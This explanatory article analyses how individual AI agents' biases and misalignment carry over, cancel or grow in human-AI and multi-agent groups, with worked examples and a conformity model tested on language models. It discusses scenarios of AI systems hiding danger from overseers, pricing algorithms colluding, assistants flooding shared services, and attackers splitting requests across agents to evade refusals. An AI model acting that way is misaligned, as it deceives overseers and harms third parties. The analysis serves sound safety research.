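# Does misalignment in individual agents carry over to human-AI groups, or grow there?

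## What it means for a group to inherit or compound misalignment

In AI safety research, misalignment means that an AI system's behaviour departs from the standard that applies to it, such as the developer's written specification, the user's wishes, or a moral norm like equal treatment. Most of this research tests one system at a time by giving a model questions or tasks and scoring its answers. But AI systems increasingly work alongside others as agents, which are programs that act and exchange messages with some independence. Trading algorithms share markets with human traders, bots edit Wikipedia beside volunteers, and some medical diagnoses combine the judgments of doctors and models. A hybrid group is a group or network in which people and AI agents both act and influence one another.

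Social psychologists have long asked whether the faults of individual members carry over to what a group does. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, asked this about juries and other all-human groups. They found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals with groups on the same bias. Across the 15 biases studied, discussion sometimes weakened the bias, sometimes strengthened it and sometimes had no effect. Strengthening was the most common result, but not by enough to support a general rule, and seven of the 15 biases had been tested in only one study.

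The question's current wording for hybrid groups comes from *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), which considers when people and machines can make up for each other's weaknesses. It gives three conditions: people and machines must err on different cases, people must rely on the machine neither too much nor too little, and group processes must "not simply inherit or compound individual-level misalignment". The two studies it cites for the last condition both used groups of AI agents with no people. In one of them (Ashery and colleagues, 2025), agents that had no bias alone settled on a strong shared one. That doesn't really fit "inherit" or "compound", so those two outcomes don't cover every case.

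### A hiring panel in numbers

Suppose a panel of three people and two AI agents chooses between two equally qualified candidates. Candidate A went to a famous university and candidate B did not. The panel is supposed to treat them evenly, so A should win half the time over many such pairs. Suppose also that each member, deciding alone, picks A 60% of the time.

The panel's decision then depends on how it combines five opinions into one. Kerr and colleagues describe this step with a *social decision scheme*, a table devised by the psychologist J. H. Davis that gives the probability of each final decision for every possible split of initial opinions. Several of their schemes produce quite different results when applied to the panel.

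If the panel in effect adopts the view of one member at random, a three-to-two split for A ends in A with probability three fifths. Over many cases the panel picks A 60% of the time, as its members do. It *inherits* the bias, meaning that the group shows the same fault as its members to about the same degree.

Under majority rule, A needs at least three of the five votes. If the members form their opinions independently, A wins 68% of the time, so a ten-point lean in each member becomes an 18-point lean in the panel. The panel *compounds* the bias even though no member persuades another, because majority rule discards the minority's opinions, and the minority more often favours B.

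A panel that cares more about harmony than about the choice might give every candidate with at least one supporter an equal chance. Candidate A then wins 53% of the time. The group is less biased than its members are alone, so the bias has mostly *cancelled*.

The panel can favour A even if every member is fair and, when deciding alone, picks A exactly half the time. Everyone at the table has heard of the university, so A's merits are easier to put into words, and any two members who favour A can persuade the other three. The panel therefore picks A 81% of the time. This bias is an *emergent fault*, a fault of the group that a researcher can't measure in any member alone.

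These figures are calculated for an invented panel and assume that its members form their first opinions independently, which two agents running on the same model may well not do.

A group can also reverse its members' preference. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated populations of agents based on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. Agents met in random pairs, each chose one of two words, and both gained points if their words matched. When the words were "straight" and "gay", agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" before any interaction, but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay".

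Measuring only the size of a bias can miss a reversal in its direction. Kerr and colleagues define relative bias as $B - b$, where $b$ is the distance of individual choices from the standard and $B$ is the same distance for group choices. If the standard is 50%, members pick A 60% of the time, and the panel picks A 40% of the time, the relative bias is zero, although the bias now hurts a different candidate. A reversal is better counted as both a cancellation of the members' fault and an emergent fault in the opposite direction.

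### Separating the group from its members

To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need to measure three things on the same cases: each member alone, the members' separate answers pooled without contact (the *non-interacting baseline*), and the group when its members interact. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) similarly distinguish the "wisdom of crowds", which aggregates independent judgments, from collective intelligence in their narrower sense, which comes from members responding to one another.

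The hiring panel shows why the baseline matters. Under majority rule, a panel of five members who have never met picks A 68% of the time. If the same five discuss each case first and the panel then picks A 80% of the time, the discussion has added only 12 points. A study that compared the panel with its individual members, who each pick A 60% of the time, would wrongly attribute all 20 points to the discussion. If the panel instead picks A 64% of the time after discussion, it is still more biased than its members, but the discussion has reduced the bias. Trying to fix the discussion would be a mistake in that case, because the voting rule is what makes the panel more biased than its members.

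The meaning of "more than the members" is less clear for a mixed panel, whose members may start from different levels. Suppose the three people are fair, picking A half the time, and each of the two agents picks A 75% of the time. The average member still picks A 60% of the time, and a majority vote of independent opinions picks A 69% of the time. The vote is worse than the average member and any of the people, but better than either agent. Research on performance has the same problem. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, report the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) that combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Either comparison would be misleading without the other. For a mixed panel, it seems safest to use the average member as the reference and to give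 the figures for people and agents separately.

The label "emergent" also needs care, because it depends on how thoroughly the researcher tested the group's members. Flint and colleagues measured an agent's individual bias before it had any past encounters. They also extracted the model's choice probabilities for every history of encounters that its limited memory could hold, and simulations run from those probabilities closely matched groups of live models. So the source of the group's bias was already present in how a single agent responds to particular histories, which testing only first choices would not reveal.

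Yasseri and colleagues treat bias as an emergent property of the whole human-machine system rather than a defect of individual models. In their recruitment example, a model learns from past hiring decisions, managers take its recommendations as objective evidence, and their decisions become training data for later models. Bias could plausibly persist and grow this way. But a model that ranks candidates unfairly by itself has an individual fault, whatever the organisation then adds to it. Calling all of the bias emergent obscures this distinction, and the three measurements are a way to estimate how much comes from the model and how much from the organisation.

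Ideally, researchers would run the whole comparison three times, with groups of people, groups of AI agents, and mixed groups. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) uses this design for the interacting groups, with people and agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 as players. The mixed groups reached good solutions faster, and both the people and the agents behaved differently in them. A further experiment mixed Gemini 2.5 agents with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. This produced a similar benefit, but overall performance was lower than in the groups that mixed people and AI. The experiments measured success at a creative task, so they don't show whether misalignment carries over or grows. They do suggest that averaging the results of an all-human group and an all-AI group won't predict what a mixed group will do.

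### How mixed groups differ from human ones

*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation. It reviews research on markets, online communities and other settings that people share with machines, and sorts the differences between these systems and all-human ones into three orders.

First-order differences exist because machines act differently from people, and they would appear even if nobody knew a machine was present. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe machines as generally more persistent than people and harder to influence, so an agent on the hiring panel might hold to its first opinion where a person would give way. This description probably fits trading algorithms and simple bots better than language-model agents, which can drop a correct answer to match a majority, as Hemmatian and colleagues point out.

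Second-order differences come from the interactions themselves. People treat machines differently from how they treat other people, and machines also interact with one another. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) that separates this effect from the first-order one. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Their partner was either a person or a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but this advantage vanished when participants learned that they were playing with a bot. The bot's strategy was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how people responded to it.

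Third-order differences are indirect. Suspecting that a machine is present can change how people act, and dealing with machines, or watching machines deal with each other, can change how people treat one another. In experimental markets described by Tsvetkova and colleagues, the presence of algorithmic traders made human traders act more rationally and brought prices closer to the underlying asset's value. On the hiring panel, the three people might start arguing with each other in numerical scores because the agents do.

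Testing members individually captures, at best, the first-order differences. A person who judges candidates fairly both alone and among other people may still judge them differently alongside an agent. Experiments on AI-only groups can't detect that change, which limits how far their results apply to hybrid groups, however large the effects are.

### Which standard the group departs from

The hiring panel had a simple standard, even treatment. Published work on groups uses several others, and the same group can meet one standard and fail another.

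One way to define misalignment in a group is to hold the group to the same rules as a single model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ethical specifications that developers train the models on to compare teams of AI agents with single agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a group as misaligned if interaction leads it away from the position it would reach if opinion started evenly split, a definition that uses no outside rule.

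Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, look at conflict inside the group. In its simplest form, their measure is the probability that two members drawn at random hold incompatible goals in a given area. A weighted version allows for how much the members care. For $n$ members it is

$$M = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\sqrt{w_i w_j}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the degree of conflict between the goals of members $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the importance that member $i$ attaches to the area.

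Kierans and colleagues' worked case has three members: a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (importance 0.6), the retailer wants to move inventory (0.7), and the recommender's goal is to maximize the bill at checkout (1.0). The conflict values are 0.5 between customer and retailer, 0.9 between customer and recommender, and 0.3 between retailer and recommender. Multiplying each by the square root of the product of the two members' importance weights gives about 0.32, 0.70 and 0.25. The average of these, 0.42, is the group's misalignment score. For groceries, where every conflict value is 0.1, the score is 0.09. Kierans and colleagues assigned the inputs, so the scores illustrate the measure and are not estimates of misalignment in any real shop. The measure also covers a single point in time and ignores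 differences in power between members. A researcher would have to apply it repeatedly to see whether interaction makes conflict grow.

A group can also be judged misaligned by the harm it does to people outside it. Tsvetkova and colleagues review simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to set anti-competitive prices without communicating. Each algorithm may serve its owner well while consumers pay more.

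| Standard | The group is misaligned if... | Example | What the standard can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's specification | its joint output breaks the rules for the model | Shen and colleagues | harms that the specification leaves out |
| Balanced start | it settles away from where an even split would lead | De Marzo and colleagues | a bias that the group reaches from an even split anyway |
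| Conflict among members' goals | its members want incompatible things | Kierans and colleagues | a bad goal that all members share |
| Harm to outsiders | people outside it bear the cost of what it does | Tsvetkova and colleagues | harm that stays inside the group |

Suppose the five members of a hiring panel all want candidate A because of the university's name, and would pick A from any starting point. The panel violates a specification that requires even treatment, and it harms candidate B. Yet it meets the balanced-start standard, and it scores zero on the measure of Kierans and colleagues, which means perfect alignment. Saying that a group "compounds misalignment" therefore means little without naming the standard. The members and the group must also be judged by the same standard, because otherwise a change of standard can look like an effect of interaction.

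Some research on creativity and conversation uses "alignment" in another sense. *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) uses "affective alignment" to mean that one side adapts to the other's emotional tone. It found that the model adapted to people, while people resisted converging with the model. A lack of alignment in this sense only means that people and AI differ, not that either has failed to meet a standard. Difference can even be useful, since Hemmatian and colleagues' first condition for a successful hybrid group is that its people and machines make different mistakes.

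## Theory: when individual faults cancel, carry over or grow

Whether members' different mistakes cancel depends on how the group combines their views and how they influence one another. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed most of the theory for groups of people, but the formulas also apply to AI agents. Hybrid groups differ from all-human groups in the inputs to these formulas, such as how often two members make the same mistake or how much one member listens to another.

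This section illustrates the arithmetic with invented figures for a panel of human and AI examiners who mark essays out of 100. The standard is the mark each essay deserves under the published marking scheme.

### Averaging

Suppose the examiners mark each essay separately and the panel averages their marks. An examiner's error has two parts, a bias that pushes marks in the same direction across essays and noise that raises some marks and lowers others.

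Averaging can't remove a bias that all members share. If every examiner gives four marks too many, the average is four marks too high whether the panel has five members or five thousand, so the panel inherits the bias. Averaging does reduce noise, by an amount that depends on how similar the examiners' errors are. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one examiner's noise, which is roughly the size of a typical error. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two examiners' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For $n$ examiners, the variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is

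$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With 25 examiners and a $\sigma$ of 10 marks, the panel's typical error is 2 marks if the examiners' errors are unrelated, but about 7.2 marks if $\rho$ is 0.5. At that correlation, 25 examiners are about as accurate as two whose errors are unrelated. Adding more examiners would hardly help, because only the second term shrinks as the panel grows.

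Examiners don't need to talk to each other to make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that can produce them, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and heat or noise in the room. AI agents that run on the same model also share their training. Hemmatian and colleagues point out that agents, unlike people, can be cloned, so a few near-duplicates can spread through a network and reduce its diversity without anyone noticing. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when similar agents all fail on the same case, their confident agreement looks to a human overseer just like successful checking.

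Adding AI examiners can make a panel less accurate if their errors are correlated, even when each agent is as accurate as a person. Ten people whose errors are unrelated have a typical joint error of 3.2 marks. Adding one equally accurate agent lowers it to 3.0. But adding ten agents, whose errors correlate at 0.5 with each other and not at all with the people's, raises it to 4.0. The ten agents get half the weight in the average, although together they are only about as informative as two independent examiners. If the panel gave the agents' average about 15% of the total weight, the joint error would fall to 2.9 marks, slightly better than the people alone.

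Biases can also cancel if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the AI agents mark 4 points too high and the people 2 points too low. A panel that is one third AI has no bias on average, while an evenly split panel marks one point too high. But the biases cancel on individual essays only if both affect the same ones. If the agents overmark polished essays and the people undermark long ones, the average over all essays could be right while many individual marks are wrong.

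### Majority voting

Now suppose the examiners vote on whether each essay passes, still without talking to each other. The French mathematician Condorcet studied such votes in 1785. His theorem assumes that members judge independently and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

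By the same mathematics, a group that votes is wrong more often than its members if each member is more often wrong than right. Eleven independent examiners who are each wrong 60% of the time will reach a wrong majority about 75% of the time, and 101 such examiners will do so about 98% of the time. So a vote can amplify a fault that an average would only pass on, as it did on the hiring panel.

Competent examiners are probably right about most essays, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who are usually right can still be mostly wrong on particular kinds of case, such as trials where witnesses seem honest but lie. Suppose 80% of essays are straightforward and 20% are misleading, and each examiner correctly judges 80% of the straightforward essays but only 40% of the misleading ones. A single examiner is then right 72% of the time overall, and a majority of eleven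 is right 84% of the time. On the misleading essays, however, the majority is wrong 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a single examiner. If those essays come mainly from students writing in a second language, the panel treats these students worse than a single examiner would. An evaluation that reported only overall accuracy would not show this difference.

Correlated errors change these results. Eleven copies of one model that always vote alike are wrong exactly as often as one copy, so the model's faults carry over to the group without growing or cancelling. In a mixed panel, if six of the eleven examiners are copies, the five people can never change the outcome. With five copies and six people, the people can overrule a wrong model only if all six vote against it. If each person is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, that happens in about 12% of the cases where the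 model is wrong.

### Unequal influence

Real panels usually discuss their decisions. The simplest model of discussion is largely due to the statistician Morris DeGroot (1974), and Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when it leads a group to the truth. Each member $i$ gives each member $j$ a fixed weight $T_{ij}$, and a member's weights add up to 1. In every round, each member replaces its opinion with the weighted average of the opinions it listens to, which may include its own:

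$$p^{(t)} = T\,p^{(t-1)}$$

where $p^{(t)}$ is the list of all opinions after round $t$. The members eventually agree as long as every member can influence every other, directly or through others, and opinions don't cycle forever. They settle on a weighted average of their first opinions. A member's weight in this final average is its influence, which depends on who listens to it and on how influential those listeners are.

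In a panel of ten examiners, nine would give an essay the right mark, while the tenth, an AI agent, would give it 10 marks too many. If they all give all ten opinions equal weight, the panel's mark ends up 1 too high. The AI could instead be a hub, with each of the nine others giving its opinion 22% of the weight and their own 78%, while the AI gives its own opinion 82% and each of the others' 2%. After one round, the AI's mark is 8.2 too high and everyone else's is 2.2 too high. After two rounds the errors are 7.1 and 3.5, and they eventually converge to 5.5. The AI's influence, meaning the weight of its initial mark in the final one, is 0.55, and each person's is 0.05.

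Nobody gave the AI more than 22% of their attention, but it gained most of the influence because it listened so little in return. If it hadn't listened at all, the whole panel would have converged on its mark. A persistent AI could therefore dominate a group whose members each think they rely on it only moderately. Unequal influence can also reduce error. If the AI were right and the nine others were each 10 marks too high, the panel would end up 4.5 marks too high, compared with 9 under equal listening.

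Golub and Jackson prove that all opinions in a growing society converge to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. They call such a society wise. A small group can prevent wisdom if everyone pays it some attention, even indirectly, and so can a group that receives much more attention than it gives. How quickly members agree has nothing to do with whether they are right.

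Their theorem assumes that members' first errors are independent and average out to zero. Spreading influence evenly therefore doesn't fix correlated errors or a shared bias. If every opinion is 4 marks too high, any weighted average of them is also 4 marks too high. Diversity may matter even when errors are independent. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) models people tracking something that keeps changing, and finds that each needs neighbours with different kinds of information. If everyone's information has the same statistical distribution, learning falls short of the best possible in every network. This could be a reason to mix people and AI agents, if their information does differ in this way.

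The order in which members form opinions can matter too. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) studies groups in which only some members start with a view. The final consensus may then reflect only a fraction of the informed members' information, even in a network that would otherwise combine it well. Each initial view counts roughly in proportion to how much of the network adopts it. An AI agent that answers before the people have thought about the question could plausibly gain influence this way.

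DeGroot's model can't explain how a panel could end up further from the right mark than its worst examiner started, because a weighted average never goes beyond the most extreme first opinion. If members instead switch to whatever view most others hold, the whole group can end up with a position that few of them started with.

### Feedback

An AI's bias can also return to it through the people it influences. Suppose the human examiners see an AI's suggested mark before deciding, and the developer retrains the AI each year on the final marks. The AI's suggestions start 2 marks too high, and the cause of that bias, such as a flaw in its other training data, adds another 2 marks each year. If the examiners carry 60% of the AI's bias into their final marks, and retraining passes on 90% of the bias in those marks, then 54% of the previous year's bias returns. The AI's suggestions are 2 marks too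 high in the first year, 3.1 in the second and 3.7 in the third, and the bias levels off at 4.3.

In general, if the source adds a bias of $b$ every round and a share $g$ of the previous round's bias returns, the total approaches

$$\frac{b}{1-g}$$

If $b$ is 2 marks, the total approaches 4 when $g$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.8, and 20 when it is 0.9. If $g$ reaches 1, the bias grows by 2 marks every year without limit in the model. Real marks can't exceed 100, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth.

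Small changes in $g$ matter most when $g$ is close to 1, which is also when a short experiment is most misleading. After three rounds, the bias has reached 88% of its final size if $g$ is 0.5, but only 27% if $g$ is 0.9. A researcher who stopped there would measure biases of 3.5 and 5.4 marks, although the second will eventually be five times the first.

Either the examiners or the developer can weaken the loop, because $g$ is the product of two shares. If the examiners carried over 30% of the AI's bias instead of 60%, the total would level off at 2.7 marks. If they noticed the bias and overcorrected for it, $g$ would be negative and the total would be less than 2. So feedback between people and AI doesn't have to make a fault grow. The outcome depends on how people respond, which researchers have to measure. The formula also assumes that people respond the same way every round.

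Feedback can also produce a bias from accurate data. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of predictive policing. Software sends more police to an area with more recorded crime, the police observe more crime there, and the software learns from their records. Ensign and colleagues (2018) showed that the share of police sent to that area can keep growing even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

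In an extreme invented case, two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records happen to show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. The software always sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and each patrol records one crime. After 100 patrols, the records show 111 crimes in one district and 10 in the other. Every entry is true, but the patrols have failed the standard of treating equally affected districts equally. The fault lies in treating the records as a fair sample when the software determined where patrols looked for crime.

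### Bad outcomes from faultless members

The examiners all had some error to pass on, but a group can also do badly when every member serves its own user as it should.

In a simple example, ten people each have an AI assistant that books medical appointments. An assistant can send the clinic one request or flood the booking system with requests. Flooding gains its user 3 points, but it slows the system, so each of the ten users, including its own, loses 1 point. Whatever the other assistants do, flooding leaves an assistant's own user 2 points better off. So all ten assistants flood the system, and each user gains 3 points and loses 10, which leaves them 7 points worse off than if no assistant had flooded it.

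This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, or a "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource each gain by overusing it. A tester who examined one assistant alone would find that it served its user well. The group fails by the same standard, because all ten users would prefer the outcome in which nobody floods, so the fault is emergent. Großmann describes a similar risk for institutions that rely on the effort it takes to submit a comment, an application or a legal filing, since AI could reduce that effort enough for submissions to overwhelm them. Pricing algorithms are a related case, except that the harm falls on people outside the group.

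The way a group combines its members' judgments can also go wrong when no member has reasoned badly. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of three employees who jointly own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. Their opinions are as follows:

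| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee consistently rejects the sacrifice, because each doubts one of the three conditions. If they vote on the sacrifice itself, they reject it unanimously. But if they vote on each condition and then apply their agreed rule, they approve it. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A team of AI agents would face it if its software split a decision into sub-questions, took a vote on each, and combined the results automatically. The team could then approve something that every agent would have rejected if asked directly.

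A different voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that, under a few undemanding conditions, no systematic procedure can always turn the members' rational judgments into rational group judgments. Judgments are rational here if they answer every question, don't contradict each other, and include everything that follows from them. A group must sometimes either accept inconsistent judgments or overrule its majority on some question.

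Approving the sacrifice may not be a mistake. Suppose all three conditions are met, and each employee judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently. Voting on the conditions then gives the right decision 72% of the time, compared with 52% for voting on the conclusion, because an employee who is wrong about a single condition votes against the sacrifice. Voting on the conditions may therefore be the better way to reach the correct decision, even when it overrules every employee, but it then fails completely to respect their wishes about the outcome.

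### The case that aligning each agent is not enough

Several authors cite problems like these to argue that making each AI agent safe by itself won't make a society of agents safe. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which companies adopt AI management software because companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, and people lose the ability to audit or stop them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

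Critch then varies the story. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers, and in another, the banks automate too instead of being left behind. The ending is the same each time because the competitive pressure to produce is the same. He calls this pressure a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Aligning or shutting down a single system or company may not stop such a process, since others can take over its part. Critch suggests both giving agents strong preferences against harming humanity and reducing the competitive pressure, and thinks both are arguably necessary.

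*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) focuses on agents that serve different people. In its example, AI agents deliver medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics company. All four clients want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian organisation wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Even if each agent serves its own client faithfully, the aid could go to the wrong people. Carichon and colleagues also warn of problems found in studies of human groups, such as conformity and members each leaving responsibility to the others. This part of their argument is weaker because it relies on AI agents behaving like the people in those studies.

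Großmann makes the most general claim, that alignment doesn't "compose", meaning that a whole may lack a property that each of its parts has. He supports the suggestion that developers should align groups of agents as well as individual ones, but argues that this moves the problem up a level, because the aligned groups will then interact with people, institutions and each other. He also cites Hammond and colleagues (2025), who list miscoordination, conflict and collusion as risks of interaction.

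Großmann acknowledges that the experiments he cites don't prove his claim. They use different definitions of alignment, and none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. They do show that safety training and shared goals don't guarantee good group behaviour, but better individual alignment might still have prevented the failures.

### What better agents could and couldn't prevent

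The natural reply is that the agents in these examples are not really aligned. A well-aligned agent would care about people other than its user, and a capable one would foresee what happens when many agents act as it does.

This reply works well for the appointment assistants. Suppose an assistant weighs every other user's losses at a fraction $w$ of its own user's. If it floods, its own user gains 2 points and the nine others lose 1 point each, so it floods only if $2 - 9w$ is positive, which means $w$ is below two ninths, or about 22%. The assistants can therefore avoid flooding without negotiating or giving other users as much weight as their own.

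Such assistants are hard to keep in use. If nine assistants flood the system and one doesn't, that one's user loses 9 points while each of the other users loses 6. The user who loses more may well switch to a different assistant. The considerate assistant is also the misaligned one if alignment is judged by the user's wishes. The reply succeeds by replacing that standard with a broader one, which someone has to persuade or require users and developers to accept.

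How much this matters depends on the cost of being considerate. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of income it reinvests. One company reinvests 95% and spends the rest on protecting people, while its rivals reinvest everything. When the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, the considerate company has grown about 6,300-fold, so competition would take a very long time to eliminate it. But if the first company to reach some goal took the whole market, even a small delay could be decisive.

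Critch's story raises the same issue. If the management systems really served their boards, they would warn the boards that their companies were heading for disaster, and honest AI advisers would warn governments too. So the story can happen only if the systems hide the danger or fail to see it, or if people hear the warnings and carry on. Hiding the danger would be an ordinary case of individual misalignment. The other possibilities are harder to rule out. Each board might agree to fewer checks on its system because its rivals had already done so, while wishing that everyone would stop. An aligned system could explain this trap to its board, but it couldn't free the company from it without an agreement among the rivals.

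Even agents with identical, impartial values can fail to coordinate. Suppose two aid planes can each reach only one of two towns, with 60 people needing help in one and 40 in the other. A single plane should go to the town with 60. If both pilots are AI agents that reason this way without communicating, both fly there and the other 40 people get no help. If each agent foresees that the other will reason as it does, the best they can do is choose at random, each going to the town with 60 with probability 60%. They then help 76 people on average, up from 60. To be sure of helping all 100, they need a message or an agreed rule that settles who goes where.

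Good intentions don't resolve the discursive dilemma, because the employees already want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. A member could notice that the votes conflict, but the group would still have to decide which vote to overrule. Good intentions don't prevent correlated errors either, because copies of a model can be sincere and still make the same mistake.

Foresight also has limits in open-ended settings. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who would give up on an unfamiliar system if an AI didn't explain the architecture, interpret some logs and adapt existing code. Each request is acceptable on its own, but together the answers make the attack feasible. An agent would refuse if it knew the group's purpose, but it may not know. If the hackers divided their questions among several agents, none would see the whole plan.

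An agent that contributed to such an attack could still have been aligned, unless alignment is judged by outcomes. Großmann argues against judging it that way, since almost any harm can be called unintended afterwards. If "aligned" means never contributing to a bad result, then aligned agents are by definition enough to make a group aligned, and no test of a single agent could establish that it was aligned. If researchers fix the standard in advance, as he proposes, they can test by experiment whether aligned agents are enough. They could check how each agent treats people other than its user, put the agents that pass into a group, and see whether the group meets the same standard.

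## A model of conformity and its tests on language models

Conformity is a group member's tendency to adopt the position it sees most others hold. De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly language models conform and used the measurements to predict when a group of agents will get stuck on an opinion its members don't favour.

### The experiment

Each group in the main experiments has 50 copies of one language model, and each copy starts with one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". The software picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the other 49 agents and the opinion each supports, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The answer becomes that agent's opinion, and the software picks the next agent. The agents don't see their own previous opinion, remember earlier rounds or give reasons. Their instructions don't tell them to agree.

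One test used Google's Gemma 3 27B and the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split consistently moved to gender self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended at one extreme and some at the other. When 45 did, almost every run ended with the group supporting biological sex classification. De Marzo and colleagues call this reversal collective misalignment.

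### From one agent's choices to the group's

De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of a group with a single number, $m$, which is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. It is +1 if all support the first, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if all support the second. They then measured the probability $P(m)$ that an agent picks the first opinion when it sees a group in state $m$. For almost all models and opinions, the results fitted an S-shaped curve:

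$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\}$$

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1. The *majority force* $\beta$ measures how closely the agent follows the group. The agent picks at random if $\beta$ is 0 and nearly always joins the majority if $\beta$ is very large. The *bias* $h$ is positive if the agent favours the first opinion and negative if it favours the second. An agent with a bias of 0.1 is undecided when $m$ is −0.1, because the others' slight majority for the second opinion offsets its bias.

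A group stops moving, on average, when the share of agents that support the first opinion equals the probability that the next agent will pick it. That share is $(1+m)/2$, so the equilibrium condition is

$$m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$$

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split then picks the first opinion 60% of the time. The equation has three solutions, at about +0.97, −0.93 and −0.20. The first two are stable states, in which about 49 of the 50 agents support the first opinion or about 48 support the second. The second state is stable because a small rise in support for the first opinion tends to reverse. At $m = -0.9$, 5% of agents support the first opinion, but an agent picks it only about 4% of the time despite preferring it, so the number of supporters tends to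 shrink.

The solution at −0.20 is a tipping point. If fewer than about 20 of the 50 agents support the first opinion, the group tends to move towards the second, and if more do, it tends to move towards the first. An evenly split group therefore usually ends up on its preferred side, although chance can carry a group of 50 across the tipping point.

If the 50 agents all saw an evenly split list and never saw each other's answers, they would split about 30 to 20. When they interact, they split about 49 to 1 or 2 to 48, depending on where the group starts. Conformity can therefore greatly strengthen the members' lean or reverse it.

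A strong enough bias removes the second stable state. As $h$ grows, that state and the tipping point move towards each other until they meet and disappear. They meet at $|m| = \sqrt{1-1/\beta}$, which is possible only if $\beta$ is above 1. Putting this value into the equilibrium condition gives the boundary between groups with two stable states and groups with one:

$$|h|=\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{arctanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

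where arctanh is the inverse of tanh. When $\beta$ is 2, the boundary is about 0.27, so the group in the example has two stable states. The formula also shows how strong a preference conformity can override:

| Majority force $\beta$ | Boundary value of $\lvert h\rvert$ | How often an agent at the boundary picks its preferred side when the others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
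| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

If $\beta$ is 3, a group can get stuck on an opinion that each member would reject nine times out of ten if the others were evenly split. Giving agents stronger individual preferences therefore protects the group only if conformity doesn't increase as well.

### How often groups got stuck

De Marzo and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $h$ for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were about political or social questions, but six were trivial, such as pizza or pasta. More than 60% of the pairs fell in the region with two stable states for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

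The test of the boundary used 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavoured. The boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from the pairs on which they recovered. Gemma 3 27B groups always ended up supporting renewable energy, even when nearly all the agents started out supporting fossil fuels. Groups running on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also recovered on the gender question on which Gemma 3 27B groups got stuck. Whether a group can get stuck depends on both the model and the question.

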